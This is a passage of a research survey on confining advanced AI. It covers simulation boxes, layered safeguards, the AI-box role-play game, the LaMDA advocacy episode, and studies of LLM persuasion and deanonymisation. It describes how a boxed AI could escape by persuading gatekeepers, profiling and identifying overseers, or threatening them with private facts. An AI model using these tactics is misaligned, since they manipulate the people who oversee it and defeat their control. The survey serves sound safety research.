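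He also described how people might open the box. If the systems seemed benign, people could allow limited communication, and later give them bodies and access to their own code. If not, people could leave them isolated and slow the simulation down. Switching it off might be unacceptable, because that would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious. Yampolskiy thinks that people should never release the AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers answers that someone will probably build an unconfined AI anyway, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

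Keeping such a world running could let information in. In a comment on Wood's post, the writer gwern argued that a virtual world able to grow an AI would need constant data and intervention from its operators. Gwern added that programs have often detected that they are running on simulated hardware.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom objected in 2012 that a virtual world stops protecting people once they want the AI's help with their own affairs. An AI cannot advise on a famine without learning about crops, prices, governments and hungry people. Its overseers have to tell it about the outside world, which gives it the knowledge Chalmers wanted to withhold and good evidence that someone outside is asking. The objection is weaker for questions in pure mathematics, which need not mention people.

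### Building an AI that does not model people

Some researchers have proposed designing AIs to be ignorant of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant ask safety researchers to work more on systems that do not model human thinking or preferences. Kumar was then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group.

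Their main reason is that overseers need an independent check on the AI's work. They imagine people inspecting an AI's designs for a city's transit system. Suppose half the designs are good, and the inspectors approve every good design and one in a hundred bad ones. About 99 in 100 approved designs are then good. But suppose the AI has learned which flaws inspectors overlook, and its bad designs have only those flaws. The inspectors then approve everything, so their approval no longer helps them distinguish good designs from bad ones. Training the AI to produce designs that people like could be enough to cause this, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

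Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that an AI with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. A programming mistake would therefore be more dangerous in such a system than in one without a model of people.

Avoiding human models would make an AI less useful. People want a transit system that suits them, for example, and it is hard to specify one without describing people. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever wrote them. Human inspection also lets information in gradually. If developers reject a flawed design, adjust the AI and try again, they select over time for systems whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure on an AI that models its inspectors directly, and they do not present their case as decisive. Avoiding human models would also make it harder for people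 to supervise how an AI reasons, because their corrections would teach it about people.

### Layers and a limited number of questions

Another response is to accept that every barrier leaks and try to make disaster unlikely for as long as people need the AI. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) models confinement on the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. A treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative starts working against its owners. His innermost defence is an AI designed to fail safely. Around that he puts monitoring and automatic shutdown, then isolation from the outside world, and finally measures for stopping an AI that has escaped. To guard against manipulation, he would protect operators' personal information, delay communication and let no single person release the AI.

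Turchin would also limit how often people use the AI. If each question carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. At 10,000 questions it falls to about 37%. He suggests using a powerful AI only once, to write a narrower program that people can use repeatedly, such as one that searches for drugs.

Adding layers appears to help even more. If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. Even 30 independent measures that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together only about 4% of the time. But Turchin notes that a capable enough agent might get through every stage, or find a way round them all. If there is a 5% chance that the AI can persuade the staff to disable every safeguard, the overall risk is at least 5%, however many safeguards there are. Chalmers's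 argument is about this kind of shared weakness, because the same people run all the layers.

Turchin does not claim that his system would contain a superintelligence. He guesses that an AI equal to about ten people working together might be useful and still controllable, and that one equal to more than a thousand would not be controllable, though he calls the first number an intuitive bet. Chalmers wanted the AI to find no sign of a designer, but Turchin would use its suspicions about its world as a safeguard. He would put one simulation inside another, so that an AI that broke out could never be sure it had reached reality and might keep behaving well in case someone was watching. He admits that this would not restrain an AI that cared about its goal as much inside a simulation as outside one.

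### A theorem about arbitrary programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) reach a conclusion like Chalmers's by a different route in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. They rely on the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

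Suppose a procedure, Harm(R, D), could always determine whether running program R on input D would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists. Alfonseca and colleagues then argue that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

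The theorem correctly rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not show that any particular box will fail. Many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. Yampolskiy makes this point in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), saying the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise. Overseers of a real box can be stricter and refuse to run anything they have not shown to be safe, though they would then refuse many harmless programs. They can also stop every run after an hour. The proof even depends on isolation working, because it assumes that T cannot hurt anyone while it runs cut off from the world.

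Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers prove some restricted programs safe, for example in train scheduling, but argue that such proofs would be out of reach for a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change, because it would need the state of the world as its input. This is a serious practical worry that brings back the conflict between safety and usefulness, but it is not part of the theorem. They also acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without any proof of safety.

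Later work keeps the distinction. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that no algorithm can decide for every AI whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a chosen standard. They add that developers could build AIs guaranteed to be aligned by combining operations already proved to be aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also defines its universal verifier as an algorithm that must work for any program.

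None of this would reassure Chalmers, because in his argument the AI gets out as a result of what a person decides after watching it. Proving that a program could not cause such a decision would require a reliable account of how people react to everything it might show them.

### Models that have already read about people

According to Wood, Chalmers considered simulated evolution the most plausible route to superhuman AI and regarded machine learning as "still hard". An AI that evolved in a sealed virtual world might begin with almost no information about people. Developers instead trained today's language models on human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned that this kind of training was much more likely to produce models of people than training in a computer-generated world.

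Such a model fails Chalmers's condition before anyone puts it in a box. It already has the information that people get sick, love their children and make exceptions to rules, though its overseers can still withhold their own names, their private lives and what they said to one another after its last answer.

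## The AI-box experiment and release by conversation

An AI that knows a lot about people in general still has to persuade the particular person who can let it out. Since 2002, people have used a game called the AI-box experiment to test whether talk alone could do this. One person plays the boxed AI and another plays the gatekeeper.

Yudkowsky devised the game because he kept having the same argument. Someone would suggest keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with one text line to its programmers, until it had convinced them it was safe. He would reply that an AI smarter than people would talk its way out, and the other person would say they could always refuse. His answer, sent to a mailing list and described in *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), was an offer to play the AI for at least two hours and pay the other person $10 if they still refused to release him.

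### The rules

The players type to each other in a private chat. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to let the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper wins by holding out for the agreed time, usually two hours, but the game continues if the gatekeeper chooses to keep talking. The AI player may lie, and may make threats and promises within the story, such as offering a cure for cancer, but may not threaten or offer anything in real life, such as a $50 bribe.

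Gatekeepers may resist however they like, including by breaking character, arguing irrationally or just repeating "no", as long as they stay in the conversation. A win for the AI counts only if the gatekeeper announces it, as Yudkowsky pointed out when a list member asked what would stop the AI player from cheating.

The players publish the result but not the conversation. When someone asked to read the first two conversations, Yudkowsky refused because he thought readers would decide that those arguments would not have worked on them. He did not intend the game to be a fair contest. He wrote that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, that would also have answered the question.

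### Who got out

Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he says he played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

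Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* says only that he and Yudkowsky got out many times but not every time.

A forum member called Tuxedage played as the AI four times in 2013. His post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* reports that, after losing once, he beat a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. He had tightened the rules so that gatekeepers could not browse the web during the game or answer every message with one letter. He then lost two games for higher stakes, which he describes in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. His stated record of three wins and three losses includes games he played as a gatekeeper.

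In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, Datawitch (2024) describes releasing the AI, played by a housemate named Ra, after about four hours. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, Double describes playing the AI and giving up, in a game that another forum member witnessed.

| Person playing the AI | Games | Releases | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 |
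| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | Thousands of dollars |
| Corwin | 26 | Many, but not all | Not stated |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 4 | 1 | $20 to play and $40 more for winning, in the game he won; $300 to play and $750 for winning, in the last two |
| Ra, 2024 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Double | 1 | 0 | None |

These reported games don't give a reliable success rate. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample of people, three releases in five games would fit a true rate from about 15% to 95% (a 95% confidence interval). But the players volunteered, and a release makes a better story than a refusal. Suppose 5 of 105 games end in release, and players write up every release but only one refusal in ten. Readers then see 5 releases and 10 refusals, so a rate of about 5% looks like 33%. Commenters under Datawitch's post mentioned games they had won as gatekeepers, and one asked whether people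 were failing to report such wins.

### What a release can show

The games do support the narrow claim that some people who were sure nobody could talk them into releasing an AI were then persuaded to do so by another person using only text. Datawitch could not imagine losing to someone of roughly equal ability before she played. Alexei, a gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage, had given him a 2% chance of winning but came close to losing a couple of times. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists.

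Tuxedage, who played the AI, was overconfident too. He put his chance of beating Alexei at 90%, before agreeing to a rule change that made winning harder, and he lost. In his other high-stakes game, he put his chance at 85% and the gatekeeper put it at less than 1%. He lost that game as well.

It is harder to know how seriously gatekeepers took the decision to release the AI. Releasing a fictional AI does no harm, so a gatekeeper who enjoyed the story or admired an argument could give in and lose only a few dollars. Yudkowsky's record seems to fit this explanation, since he won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes games. But the pattern could be chance, because three wins placed at random among five games would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time. Some players also argue that large bets distort the game in the other direction, as a gatekeeper with $5,000 at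 stake has a reason to refuse even if release would be the right choice in the story.

Another suspicion is that the gatekeepers gave in to publicise the danger of AI. In the forum discussion *AI in a box*, Arepo (2011) passed on a friend's suggestion that Yudkowsky had argued to the gatekeepers that they should do so. Yudkowsky says he neither bribed anyone nor violated the spirit of the experiment. For two of Tuxedage's games, a third person read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which makes cheating less likely but does not explain the gatekeeper's reasons. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted reader could report a few bits of information about each game, including whether the gatekeeper had given in to help the cause.

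The main defence of secrecy is that a published argument would give readers false confidence, because an AI could use a different argument on each of them. Datawitch adds that the conversation included private things and would have gone differently in public. But secrecy also keeps the transcripts from people who might one day guard a real AI and would want to study them. Tuxedage's last opponent, who had read his earlier posts about the game, said there was a large chance he would have given in without them, so studying past attacks seems to have helped him.

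Critics also object to the rule that gatekeepers must keep talking. Double planned to threaten the gatekeeper with two and a half hours of disgusting text, and a commenter replied that a real gatekeeper would turn away and call for the AI to be shut down. Datawitch answers this kind of objection by pointing to the AI player's handicaps. The player is not superintelligent, cannot copy themselves to another computer, and has a few hours to persuade the gatekeeper instead of the gatekeeper's whole career.

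Another commenter there compared the game to prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day and rarely get out. Prisons are better evidence than the game of how ordinary people behave when the consequences are real. However, guards seldom hope that a prisoner will cure a disease, and no prisoner is far more intelligent than every guard. It is plausible that a superintelligence would talk its way out where a person sometimes does, but the game cannot test this.

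Language models can now play either the AI or the gatekeeper, and hobbyists have tried this. In one recreation, the model was told in its instructions that it was taking part in a simulation. A model playing the gatekeeper also has no job to lose and no family to protect, so its decision is weak evidence of what a person would do. Controlled trials in which models try to persuade people are more informative.

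Yudkowsky now treats the game as a minor part of the case against boxing. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the idea that laboratories might box advanced AI "rather quaint", because the labs work hard to connect their systems to the internet. A footnote cites the game but says the other player staked $20 and Yudkowsky staked nothing. In his 2002 account, he would pay $20 if he failed. The discrepancy is small, but without transcripts, readers have to rely on the players' recollections.

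The gatekeeper's job has not disappeared either. Employees of AI companies still read what a new model writes and help decide whether to release it, as another commenter on Datawitch's post points out. The commenter suspects that many of these employees overestimate how hard they are to fool.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022, outside any role-playing game, a Google software engineer named Blake Lemoine took the side of an AI he was testing. He had come to believe that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (2022), written by participants in a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that he then described LaMDA as "a sweet kid", made confidential information about it public and invited a lawyer to represent it. He also told a member of the House Judiciary Committee that Google was acting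 unethically. Google eventually fired him.

Lemoine lost his job over his actions, whereas the game has no real consequences. But LaMDA itself stayed on Google's computers. Confidential information reached the outside world, and LaMDA's influence on Lemoine had effects there too.

Nothing shows that LaMDA was trying to bring any of this about. It was trained to produce fitting replies, and the trainees describe the episode as accidental social engineering. They think LaMDA was most likely neither sentient nor capable of pursuing goals. The case shows that a system can gain an advocate without planning to. It doesn't show how often testers would react this way, because it is a single case and Lemoine's own beliefs may have mattered as much as anything LaMDA wrote.

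### Why conversation gives an AI so much room

A conversation is open-ended, so the AI can raise any subject. It can move from a medical question to the gatekeeper's loneliness or to whether keeping it locked up is cruel.

A conversation is also two-way, so the AI can adapt to the gatekeeper's replies. Suppose the AI has 1,024 possible appeals, and only one would persuade this gatekeeper. If it tries them in random order and learns nothing from the replies, it will need about 512 attempts on average. If each reply reveals which half of the remaining list contains the right appeal, ten replies are enough to find it. Real replies are much less informative, and for some gatekeepers the list may contain no appeal that works.

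This search is shorter when the AI player already knows the gatekeeper. Datawitch, who lived with Ra, listed Ra's knowledge of them among Ra's advantages. Tuxedage advises people never to play against friends, partly because a friend can tailor the arguments better. Tuxedage knew Alexei before their game but misjudged his personality and chose the wrong approach. Alexei was also familiar with Tuxedage's methods.

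A gatekeeper can also mislead the AI on purpose. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent fed him false signals, and he did not notice until about halfway through the game. By then he had put much of his effort into methods that did not suit this person. A superintelligence might detect such a bluff sooner, but the accuracy of its picture of the gatekeeper would still depend on the evidence the gatekeeper provides.

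The length of the conversation also matters. Datawitch's game ran to about twice its official length before the release, and the game against the anonymous gatekeeper lasted five hours. Alexei had to leave when his time was up, and Tuxedage believes he would probably have won if Alexei had stayed. If a conversation ends at a fixed time, whether or not the gatekeeper wants to continue, the AI can't get more time by persuading the gatekeeper.

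The trainees who wrote about Lemoine treat every channel as a way for overseers to study the AI and for the AI to influence overseers. They recommend opening a channel only if the expected scientific benefit exceeds the expected harm, starting with the tests that yield the most knowledge per bit. An automatic test that reports a whole-number percentage has 101 possible results, so it carries at most about 6.7 bits. By comparison, the game against Alexei ran to about 13,000 words. For a sufficiently capable AI, they think a team should often remove a researcher from the conversation instead of adding one, because each reader is another person the AI might persuade.

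They admit that counting bits is crude, because a page someone reads in a hurry can be more dangerous than the same page after a week of discussion.

### Several gatekeepers and slower decisions

Whether several gatekeepers are safer than one depends on how many of them must agree to release the AI. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of five gatekeepers, and that persuading one does not affect the others. If all five must agree, the chance of release is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If any one of them can open the box alone, it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Adding staff to a laboratory therefore makes it less secure if each of them can plug in the network cable.

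The figure of 0.2% also depends on the five people deciding independently, and colleagues rarely do. The same argument may convince all of them, or the first person convinced may persuade the rest, who trust a colleague more than they trust the AI. Arepo proposed choosing gatekeepers with opposed beliefs, such as a firm religious believer and a confirmed atheist, plus a stranger picked at random. The stranger would talk to the AI separately, the others would talk to it only as a group, and release would require everyone to agree. This makes it harder to find one appeal that works on everyone, but the AI could still offer something they all want, such as a cure for cancer.

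Delay helps most when persuasion wears off. After releasing Tuxedage, SoundLogic came to disagree with his own decision. He said he had gone through a phase of wanting to let the AI out, which lasted quite a while. If release took effect only after a week without contact with the AI, he might have changed his mind in time. Without the ban on contact, the AI could use that week to renew its case. Delay would have done little about Lemoine, whose belief lasted long enough for him to find a lawyer and contact Congress.

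A laboratory can also split control so that no one person can release the AI, for example by requiring two people to enter separate codes. This stops one persuaded employee from opening the box, but not from leaking documents or campaigning for the AI in public, as Lemoine did. The code holders also need to know who is asking them to act. Current language models can pass as human in text conversations of five or fifteen minutes, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, so a typed message that seems to come from a colleague is poor evidence that a colleague sent it. The two code holders could meet in person instead.

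The people who can change these rules are not bound by them. The trainees expect that overconfident managers may eventually order a release, especially if they think a competitor is about to deploy its own system. The gatekeepers could then release an unsafe AI even if they all followed the procedure correctly.

Estimates of how much these precautions would help are mostly guesswork. Yudkowsky's first two games each had a single gatekeeper, so they did not test shared decisions. The trainees propose a "Box Contest" to measure the effect. One player, the researcher, would earn points by getting correct answers to scientific questions from a team of persuasion experts playing the AI. The researcher would choose which of the box's channels to open, and would lose many points if the team got out. Average scores over many games would show which boxes let researchers learn the most at a given risk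 of release, at least against human persuaders.

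## Persuasion trials in which the AI knows facts about the person

Players of the AI-box game think it helps to know the gatekeeper, but a few dozen games between hobbyists are too little evidence to show how much. Larger studies have since found that language models are good at working out facts about people from what they write. Having such facts has improved the models' ability to persuade people much less than this ability might suggest, at least in the settings researchers have tried.

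### What a model can tell from someone's writing

People give away facts without stating them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The writer probably lives in Melbourne, because this way of turning at a junction is typical of that city. Slang, working hours, school memories and complaints about prices can give similar clues about a writer.

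To measure this, the researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the comments and noted what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, home and place of birth. Then they gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Agreement was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%). The researchers didn't check their answers with the writers, so they and the model may sometimes have made the same mistake.

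Deleting the obvious clues only partly prevented GPT-4 from inferring personal facts. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial software that removes places, names, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy in guessing where people lived fell from about 86% to about 55%. The software worked best on facts that people had stated outright. For the facts that human readers had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell by only about 8 percentage points.

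An AI can also steer people towards revealing more. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues told a chatbot to be good company while secretly finding out where the other person lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and the researchers told the simulated users not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed 59.2% of the facts correctly. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated users.

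These results came from early models, and even simple programs can detect some of the same signals. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that basic classifiers could often guess Reddit users' gender, country or personality type better than chance, though the results varied a lot by trait and forum.

### From a description to a name

If an AI knows that its overseer is one of a large company's 10,000 employees, it needs another log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information to identify them. A fact that is true of one employee in N supplies log₂ N bits, and the bits add up if the facts are independent.

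| What the AI learns | Share of employees | Bits | Employees left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| She is in her early forties | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 500 |
| She grew up in Australia | 1 in 25 | 4.6 | 20 |
| She designs computer chips | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 1 |

The task is a little harder than the last row makes it look. On average, about one of the other 9,999 employees will also fit the whole description by chance, so the overseer is the only match about 37% of the time. A fifth fact, true of one employee in 20, raises this to about 95%.

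Facts also overlap, so an AI that already knows someone lives in Melbourne gains nothing from learning that they live in Australia. If each of five independent guesses has an 85.5% chance of being right, all five are right only 46% of the time, and a single wrong guess would remove the real overseer from the list. A practical system therefore has to weigh the clues together.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use large language models (LLMs) to identify people from their online posts. One test used 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and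 made no guess for almost all the others. It therefore identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision), at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

In a larger test, a system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When the researchers set its confidence threshold high enough that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from one that had identified people by their film ratings, found 0.1%.

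Increasing the number of candidates gave people little protection. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The amount people had written about the same topics mattered far more. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums, recall at the same precision was 3.1% for users with one film in common across forums and 48.1% for those with ten or more. All these figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link their accounts in public may not care much about anonymity.

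Another of their tests is closer to an overseer's position because its subjects had been talking to an AI. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews in which its model asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their work. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research. Their system named nine, apparently correctly, misidentified two, and gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

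All this would be harder for a boxed AI, because it cannot search the web and nobody is likely to give it a list of staff. It would have to recognise the overseer from something it read in training, which is plausible for a well-known researcher but unlikely for a new technician. But it may not need a name, since an overseer who mentions a sick daughter has told it something more useful for persuasion than one who only signs their messages.

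### Does knowing the person help the AI persuade?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 online debates with 900 people in the United States. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and covered a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

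The researchers compared every group with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side were 81.2% higher (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When it did not have them, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having the facts did not measurably help human debaters.

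Salvi and colleagues withdrew the original article's claim that the facts explained this difference after finding a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). GPT-4 with the facts raised the odds by 48.7% compared with GPT-4 without them, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. If half of the participants would have reached some level of agreement without the facts, a 48.7% rise in the odds would bring that share to about 60%. The benefit might therefore be large or nonexistent. The comparison rests on only 150 debates of each kind.

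Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) got a clearer answer from a much larger set of experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

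Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the AI to the person. The simplest gave the AI the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. Another trained models on earlier conversations labelled with this kind of information and nine demographic and political details. The third used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that participant. On average across the methods, personalisation moved opinions by a further 0.43 percentage points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it moved opinions by 8.5 points, so personalisation made the AI about 5% more persuasive. No single method added more than 1 point.

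Other changes to the AI did more:

| Change to the AI | Points added |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

The models persuaded best when they made many claims about the issue. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. An AI can use this method on an overseer it knows nothing about, and it would work best on subjects the overseer cannot check.

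### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may be statistical noise. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants as Salvi and colleagues, whose corrected interval includes both very small and large benefits.

The designs also differ in how much the AI could learn about participants from the conversation itself. Participants in the British experiments could take up to ten turns discussing topics such as rents or immigration. Their replies would reveal something about them, and the AI could adapt to those replies even in the "non-personalised" group. The American debates had only three short stages, and participants argued a side that the researchers had assigned at random, so what they said revealed less about their beliefs. Receiving six facts in advance might therefore have helped GPT-4 more. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

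Personalisation can only help if different arguments work on different people. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small effect they found as a sign that, on political issues, people differ only slightly in what persuades them. The same may not be true of personal decisions. A parent and a person without children might respond about equally to a statistic on school spending, but very differently to an offer to treat a child's illness.

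Smaller studies have had mixed results. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, across studies with 1,788 participants in all. But in *Tailored Truths* (2025), an AI that personalised its side of a debate did worse than a fixed written argument. An AI that combined personal details with statistics, some of them invented, did better than either.

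Tailoring an appeal to wrong information about a person seems to work worse than not tailoring it at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies in which language models wrote appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to a different sort of person did worse than generic ones in both.

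One trial resembles guarding a boxed AI in that the AI argued against expert advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) gave 407 people an assistant and a fictional scenario about which they had no prior knowledge or opinions. The researchers varied whether the assistant was warm and whether it tailored its arguments to the user's context. The most persuasive version was neither warm nor personalized.

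### From survey participants to overseers

The participants in all of these trials had little reason to resist persuasion. Most of the trials measured opinions on public issues, or small decisions, among strangers who talked to an AI for a few minutes. They did not test whether a trained person would break a rule and give an AI access to a network.

A person's opinions on a subject don't reliably predict their actions on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the two effects were uncorrelated. A laboratory that tested only how well a model changes opinions could therefore misjudge how well it would persuade an overseer to act.

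Training should make overseers harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether reading a short general warning helped people resist a model that was trying to change their views, and found that it gave some protection. An overseer would get much more preparation, and would also have colleagues and written rules. But an overseer may badly want what the AI offers, and the AI could use far more intimate facts than age and party.

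Time is the other large gap. The nearest evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited American voters, who used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. They then assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

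Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The open conversation would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 64th, and the eight weeks of quiet argument would move them to about the 51st. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect of the quiet argument grew over time.

Long contact had so little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention. Those who did moved more, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, but still much less than people who had the open conversation. An AI would have many more openings with an overseer, whose job is to discuss its behaviour, its limits and whether it is safe. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to talk about social media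 with a chatbot that quietly favoured it. These conversations moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The field experiment is good evidence that months of contact do not automatically make people easy to influence. It is weaker evidence about a person whose job is to talk with the AI about the AI. Velez and colleagues also did not vary how much the chatbot knew about its users, so their result cannot show whether a detailed profile would have helped it persuade them.

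An average shift of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by 0.43 points, or that one person in a hundred moved by 43 points and nobody else moved. The difference may matter little in an election, but it matters a lot for a boxed AI, which may need to persuade only one overseer. A trial to test for this would put people in charge of a simulated box, give the AI profiles of a randomly chosen half of them, and count how many in each half granted access. If 1% did so without a profile and 2% with one, the researchers would need about 2,300 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

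### What withholding information can still do

Even if a model has read a great deal about people in general, its overseers can keep it from finding out much about themselves.

The simplest step is to make the questions anonymous. They could all reach the AI from the same account, without names, greetings or small talk. The work on Reddit comments suggests that deleting names and places would not be enough, because wording reveals so much. A colleague or a separate program could rewrite the questions in a uniform style, or overseers could choose questions from a form. Both would make the questions less precise, and their subjects would still reveal something. Asking fewer and shorter questions should also help, since people with more writing in common across two accounts were much easier to match.

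Rotating overseers limits how much the AI can learn about any one person. Suppose each session reveals 2 bits about the overseer. After seven sessions with the same person, the AI has 14 bits, enough to narrow 10,000 employees to about one. If a new overseer takes over after every three sessions, the AI learns at most 6 bits about each one, which leaves about 156 people. If the AI also cannot tell when the overseer changes, it may keep tailoring its arguments to someone who has left. The donation studies suggest that this would work worse than not tailoring them at all.

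Rotating overseers gives the AI more people to try to persuade, as does adding gatekeepers when any one of them can open the box. Rotation therefore makes most sense for overseers who only read and ask questions. New overseers may also miss slow changes in the AI's behaviour that a long-serving one would notice.

Erasing the AI's memory between sessions limits what it can learn even further. In the example, the AI would start from nothing each time and never learn more than 2 bits, provided nobody pastes in old transcripts or leaves it files from earlier sessions. But the overseer still remembers the earlier sessions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's AI kept summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a questionnaire, and a third's had no information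 from outside the session. People in all three groups felt closer to the AI each day, at about the same rate.

Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. In an exploratory analysis, Akbulut and colleagues found that personal disclosures rose from day to day in every group, and fastest with the AI that remembered. Erasing memory may therefore limit what the AI learns about people in two ways, because it keeps less and people tell it less. It would not stop an overseer from growing fond of the AI, so a laboratory worried about attachment would also have to rotate its staff.

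How much it helps to keep personal facts from a boxed AI depends on how the AI would try to get out. If it relied on ordinary argument, and the results of the British experiments apply, withholding those facts would reduce its persuasive effect by only about a twentieth. The case for secrecy is stronger if the AI could use a private fact as a threat, which none of these trials allowed.

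## AI agents that used private facts to put pressure on people

An argument gets a gatekeeper to open the box by convincing them that it is right to do so. A threat can work even if the gatekeeper still thinks opening the box is a terrible idea, because refusing would harm them too much. To make such a threat, an AI needs a fact that the gatekeeper wants to keep private and a way to reveal it.

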